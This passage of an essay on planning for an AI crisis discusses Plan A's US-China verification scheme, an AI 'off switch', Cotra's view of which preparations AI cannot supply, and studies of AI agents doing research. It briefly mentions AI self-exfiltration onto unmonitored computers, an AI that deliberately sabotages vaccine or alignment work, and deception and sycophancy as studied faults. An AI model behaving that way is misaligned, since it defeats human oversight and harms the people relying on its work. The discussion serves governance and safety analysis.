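The team calculates that a country would need more than a decade to secretly build a dangerously powerful system with the missing 1.5 per cent. Meanwhile, both countries would raise the permitted level of AI ability together, stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and spend roughly ten years making sure anything stronger would be safe.

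The contributor to Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change happens only in a crisis and that the future belongs to people who have a plausible plan ready. But the team behind Plan A does not think its own plan is likely to happen. It puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). This raises the question of how much of the plan would be useful in the other 80 to 95 per cent of cases.

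Even if China refused to take part, the measures inside the United States would still make sense. They include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, hiring more government experts and requiring companies to keep, say, 80 per cent of their computing power for customers and use only 20 per cent for research. Kokotajlo was already moving in that direction by the end of July. He told the interviewer that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese progress depends so much on American progress. Only a few weeks earlier, the plan had centred on the joint agreement, so the order of its steps changed within a month.

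If AI progress slowed, most of the timetable would be pointless. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten wished the team had considered this possibility more. The inspections would have been a waste in that case, though not a ruinous one. The team estimates that the first round of verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that later verification would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

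The American government could also take over the AI companies. A reader of the announcement complained that the scenario leaves this out, although a president under pressure might find it the easiest option to explain to voters. The two countries could still inspect each other's data centres, but the rules for private companies would need rewriting.

The plan would fail completely if people learned to build dangerous AI with a few ordinary computers because, as the contributor to Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, inspectors could not find them all.

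Openness about research is probably the part of Plan A that depends least on which crisis the plan imagines. Companies would publish how they train their models and what is happening in their research. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post on the plan, singles this out as the part worth having, because people "could learn what's scary and stop doing that". After the July break-in at Hugging Face, other companies waited until late August for the details, and this rule would have helped them even without a treaty. It would also help if the crisis turned out to be a company using AI to gain political power, since outsiders could see what values it was training its models to have.

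Under Plan A, if the agreement breaks down, the countries are supposed to destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one. But a government that has just stopped trusting its rival would have strong reason to keep its data centres.

Kokotajlo, the plan's main author, expects the United States and China to work together much as the Americans and Soviets did in the Second World War, when staff on both sides were constantly in touch, rather than mainly through something like a treaty. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials talking all the time, so he is counting on working relations as well as on the written plan. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 is a small start toward that kind of contact.

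### Building an off switch first

A 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute depends less on predicting the crisis. The institute is a research non-profit whose staff think that AI much cleverer than people would probably lead to human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its Technical Governance Team recommends that governments build an "off switch" before they agree to use it. The off switch is the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to halt dangerous AI work around the world.

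The team wants a long halt but argues that people who disagree should still want the ability to stop. The same monitoring would help against terrorists who use AI or the theft of a dangerous model. The switch could also have several levels, so governments might shut down one misbehaving system, pause the most advanced work for some months, or ban it for decades, depending on what had happened and how much support they had.

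The Treasury could carry out the bank rescue law in ten days because the banks already existed and the government knew how to send them money. But the technology for checking what a data centre is doing would take another one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten. A president who ordered a halt to AI development tomorrow could tell American companies to stop, but would have no reliable way to show China that they had, or to check that Chinese companies had stopped too.

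An off switch would be useful in an accident, a dispute between rivals or a conflict with an AI system, as long as the dangerous work needs large numbers of chips that inspectors can find. It would do little against a system that had already copied itself onto unmonitored computers. The team admits that an emergency could persuade governments to halt only if people survive it.

Separating the power to halt from the decision to halt may be harder in politics than in a written plan. Swagel found it "doubly unimaginable" that Congress would create a rescue fund in the spring of 2008 without the Treasury immediately using it. AI companies might reasonably suspect that an off switch would also be used immediately, especially when its proponents openly want a halt. Whoever controls the switch would also have considerable power. The team accepts that governments could abuse it and suggests a treaty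 that binds all its members equally, but it has not worked out the design, which it lists among its most important open questions.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists software among Plan A's rules that would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in the data centres at any time. After an accident, this would reduce the coordination needed to stop them. In a dispute over Taiwan, each government could use it to shut down a large part of the other's economy, which might make both more careful or might tempt one to act first.

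### Does a detailed plan do harm?

A detailed plan gives opponents something to attack. Astral Codex Ten's post on chip rules replied to people who thought the plan amounted to a surveillance state. Dave Friedman makes a more serious criticism in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that Beijing might agree to Plan A because it gives China access to American methods and time to catch up, but that those concessions are the ones most likely to make Washington reject it. A deal that kept America far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the two governments agree only to watch each other, and leave everything else to be settled by whoever can bargain harder.

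Paulson avoided this trouble by keeping the memo private and asking for less than he might need, which he could do because he was in office. A non-profit cannot quietly put its plan into a bill. It has to persuade people in public, so it may as well hear the objections before the crisis. A vague plan would not prevent objections either. The Treasury's first request caused an uproar because it was only three pages long and because one clause would have stopped courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions.

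People who have argued publicly for a detailed plan may also find it hard to abandon. Paulson spent two weeks telling Congress that buying assets was the answer, and when he dropped the idea, many people concluded that he had been looking after Wall Street. The AI Futures Project has tried to protect itself by calling its plan provisional, and Kokotajlo's change of mind in July suggests that he means it. Supporters of a plan may be less flexible than the people who wrote it, particularly politicians who have voted for it.

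The Treasury memo suggests that planners can be specific without relying on a single forecast by working out several options and choosing between them when the crisis comes. The AI Futures Project made a start on this in an earlier post, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, which sorted strategies for advanced AI into Plans A, B, C and D, with only a minimal summary of each. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published after Plan A, notes that many of its research proposals would matter only in a world that had already slowed AI down a great deal. A president who could not get China to agree would need one of the other plans worked out as fully as Plan A. Without one, the government might end up with something like the one-page White House accord.

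## Will AI make plans laid beforehand obsolete?

A president who needed another plan quickly could ask an AI system to write one, and might have twenty by the next morning, all taking account of what had happened the day before. Generals have never had that option. An army fights with much the same people who did its planning, and officers who discard a plan on the first day of a war are no cleverer than when they wrote it. People who compare an AI crisis with a war usually point out that the crisis may lack trained staffs, experience, a commander or an enemy, but they less often mention that it would bring an enormous number of new AI workers who can plan.

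That makes it fair to ask why anyone should plan now. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, describes a common view among safety researchers that most useful work will happen at crunch time and today's work is marginal. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find drugs much faster than people can, searching for them by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for many projects but argue that some preparations can't wait. *You should delay engineering heavy research*, another forum post, advises safety researchers to put off projects that later models will make easy, and calls choosing what to do now a skill in itself.

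How much value early work loses depends on whether AI systems build on it or only produce more results alongside it. A hundred researchers' results hardly matter if they are simply added to those of a hundred thousand AI researchers. But if the AI systems build on the early results, good early work could make all the later work better.

### Cotra's rule

Ajeya Cotra discussed this problem in an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin recorded in October 2025, when she worked for Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The leading AI companies all expect to use AI to make later AI safe, and Cotra thinks this is sound in principle. Once AI has automated AI research, she would direct as much of its labour as possible to protective work, such as aligning the next generation of systems, patching software before hackers find the holes, and detecting new diseases.

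Her rule is to prepare what the AI systems of that time will be least able to supply. They will understand the situation better than anyone does now and will work faster. People can contribute things that inherently take a long time, above all physical infrastructure and social consensus.

AI learns fastest where it gets quick feedback. Companies can train a model on millions of programming attempts because a program either runs or it doesn't. Readers can also tell quickly whether a policy paper looks good, so Cotra expects AI to become good at writing papers that people like. Training it to run a team of thousands of people and robots for a year would be much harder. Social consensus is also slow to form. Cotra thinks the idea of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down has to circulate for years before officials would even consider asking an AI system to work out the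 details. People from both countries would probably still have to meet and agree to it.

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, expects AI to greatly expand people's ability to design and build things, including defences and systems for checking that a rival is keeping an agreement. He therefore thinks governments may change course late but quickly, and that having the right concepts and workable plans ready matters most. Drexler and Cotra agree on getting ideas into circulation early, but they differ on how soon AI will speed up physical work as well as paperwork. Cotra is probably right about the start of an AI critical period, because people will still have to do physical work such as pouring concrete.

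### When AI help would arrive in time

The rule assumes that AI will be a great help. Cotra thinks this depends on several conditions, including that there is a window of at least about six months in which AI is very useful but still controllable, and that people notice the window coming. If a system became vastly superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to use it for protection.

AI also has to be good at more than AI research. Cotra worries about systems that are very good at improving other AI systems but poor at everything else. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a 2026 forum post, likewise treats the order in which AI automates alignment and capabilities research as extremely important. Cotra expects AI to lag less in safety research than in negotiation or moral philosophy, since much safety research resembles the machine learning work that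 models already do well. People could also use AI that is good at AI research to train other systems in the missing skills.

Finally, people need to be able to rely on what the AI produces, because checking all of it slows the work down. If they skip the checks, they may hand control to a system that works against them, and Cotra points out that such a system would have reason to do a bad job on vaccines as well as on alignment.

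She thinks the most likely reason the plan would fail is that companies won't put much effort into it. None has promised a particular share of its AI labour, and a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able workers might assign 100 of them to safety. If the plan fails for any of these reasons, people will face the crisis with little more than what they prepared beforehand, so early preparations will matter more.

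### AI as a military planner

Military staffs already use language models to write plans. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, describes how he and other planners used them at the headquarters of US Forces Japan. The models saved a lot of time drafting and revising coherent plans, but they could not determine which aims should come first when resources were too limited for all of them.

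The headquarters has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and deal with diplomats, often all at once. Each plan the models produced organized these jobs neatly, but usually by putting one under another in a way that didn't fit. New versions took little effort, so the planners made several and looked at where each failed. They concluded that no single scheme would work and advised the commander to accept three separate roles. They might not have reached this useful conclusion if they had spent weeks polishing one version.

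But Denzel has also seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as a substitute for a decision. Before AI, the labour of planning made people dwell on the difficult parts. A staff that gets its plan in a minute has the document, which Eisenhower called worthless, but may skip the study that he valued. This is one planner's account, with no comparison group, and the models have improved since. His point about skipping the study would apply to better models too, perhaps more strongly, because their plans would look more finished.

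### AI as a researcher

Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave research to the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults of AI models to fix, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a way of training a small model, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen.

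For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

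The agents depended on earlier human work, which makes that result less discouraging than it looks for anyone writing a research agenda now. They began with a survey of published research, and 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy built on an approach from a 2023 paper. Without the survey, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 29.4 per cent with it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. People had also made most of the tests, and without a test for a fault the agents would have had no target. In this study, AI made at least some of people's earlier work more useful.

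Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder kind of task, answering the central questions of two unpublished papers. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, and the original papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. The graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

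The agents planned their time sensibly and then ignored the plan. One set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. It tested its most ambitious idea on too little data, gave it up, and never seriously reconsidered it. Both agents' AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

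Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. Other evidence also suggests that being able to check the work matters a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports demonstrations in which AI completed software projects that would take people months or years. In those projects, it was easy to tell whether the program worked. A plan for an AI critical period is much more like the two rejected papers, since nobody can run it to see whether it works.

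### Will anyone outside the companies get the AI?

A government or charity that counts on AI help also has to get access to it. Cotra suggests that a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best models to itself, or might sell access at a price few could pay, because it could use the same computers to train something stronger.

She expects access to be fairly open at the start, when the leading companies are close together and need customers. She is less sure about later, since AI that improves AI could widen the gaps between them. Some models were already out of reach in 2026, such as Anthropic's best internal one and GPT-6 Astra with its full hacking abilities. OpenAI restricted Astra for safety, but this also meant a hospital could not use those abilities to find security holes in its own software.

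Cotra suggests several hedges. A foundation could own chips, rent them out in ordinary times and use them itself in the crisis, provided it has a deal with a company to run the latest models on them. It could also buy shares in companies such as Nvidia, whose value should rise with demand for computing. Suppose a foundation sets aside $100 million and the price of computing triples. If it held only cash, it could buy a third of what it had planned. If half the money was in shares that also tripled, it would have $200 million, enough to buy two-thirds. Shares don't help if companies refuse to sell computing, so a signed agreement for access is probably the more valuable hedge.

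A funder that has the money also needs a way to approve spending it. At Cotra's foundation, a junior employee usually proposed a grant, and two to four layers of managers then considered it. She doubted that this process would work for spending a billion dollars on AI labour, but did not know what should replace it. People could settle that question in a few meetings if they held them before the crisis.

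### Ranking five preparations

Cotra's rule gives different results for different preparations. She did not rank the five below, but her reasoning suggests this order, starting with the one that would be hardest for AI to replace.

| Preparation | What AI could probably supply at the time | What it probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vaccine factory | Designs for vaccines and for the building | A finished, staffed and approved factory within weeks |
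| 2. Draft treaty | Better wording within hours | Officials in both countries who already know the idea and take it seriously |
| 3. Contact list | Names and telephone numbers | A reason for the people on it to trust the caller |
| 4. Research agenda | Most of the experiments and many of the ideas | Reliable judgement about which questions matter |
| 5. Threat forecast | A newer and probably better forecast | Very little |

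The vaccine factory comes first because almost all of it takes a long time to put in place, but it is also expensive and would be useless in a crisis that involves no disease. It should at least be able to switch from one vaccine to another. If Drexler is right about how quickly AI will help people build things, the factory's advantage shrinks.

A treaty draft that is filed away without discussion ranks much lower, because its value lies in the arguments it starts, as Plan A did when readers disputed its terms. A contact list also ranks much lower, because an AI system could compile one in seconds and the value lies in already knowing the people on it. But a contact list costs almost nothing and people need it in the first hour, so an organization with little money should start there despite its low rank.

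A research agenda that lists well-defined experiments will probably become outdated quickly. An agenda could direct a great deal of AI labour if it identifies dangerous faults that nobody can yet measure and leads someone to build tests for them. Company leaders also have to respect the agenda, because they will decide what most of the AI systems work on.

Forecasts go out of date fastest. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published predictions about AI progress that year. Weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called those about software engineering "much too conservative". People still need a forecast now, because deciding which factory to build requires some idea of the threat, but there is little point in saving it for the crisis.

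### Who could judge the AI's plans?

None of these five items is the knowledge that Eisenhower thought people gained from planning. If AI can supply that too, his claim that planning is essential becomes harder to defend. The best reply is that somebody will have to choose among the AI's plans, and people who have never worked on the problem will choose badly.

There is some evidence for this. Kirgis and colleagues could see what was wrong with the agents' papers because they had spent months on the same questions. A reviewer with a few hours might have missed it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Automated safety research could look convincing but contain a serious mistake, and a company would then go ahead with a dangerous system, confident that it was safe. This could happen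 even if the AI was not trying to deceive anyone.

For some plans, people don't need that knowledge. A health minister who has never thought about pandemics can accept an AI-designed vaccine after doctors have tested it. AI reviewers can also help. In the Kirgis study, they found many of the faults that the human experts found, but they listed the worst among many minor complaints, and the agents could not tell which to take seriously. An official with no background in the subject might have the same difficulty.

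The objection therefore supports the positive half for decisions that nobody can test first, such as whether to sign a treaty, stop training a model or trust a safety argument. The people who decide need the knowledge themselves or a trusted adviser who has it. They may also gain it through a different kind of planning. Officials could ask a model for several plans to handle a stolen AI system, work out where each would fail, and argue about which risks they would accept. They would learn about both the problem and the model's tendencies. Cotra thinks governments are behind industry in using AI, partly because of their own rules, so many officials may get their first real practice during the crisis.

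A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could have one group of officials spend a week planning for a crisis, then give that group and a second group that had not planned the same AI-written crisis plans, with several serious errors planted in them. If the planners found no more errors than the others, there would be much less reason to make busy officials plan in advance.
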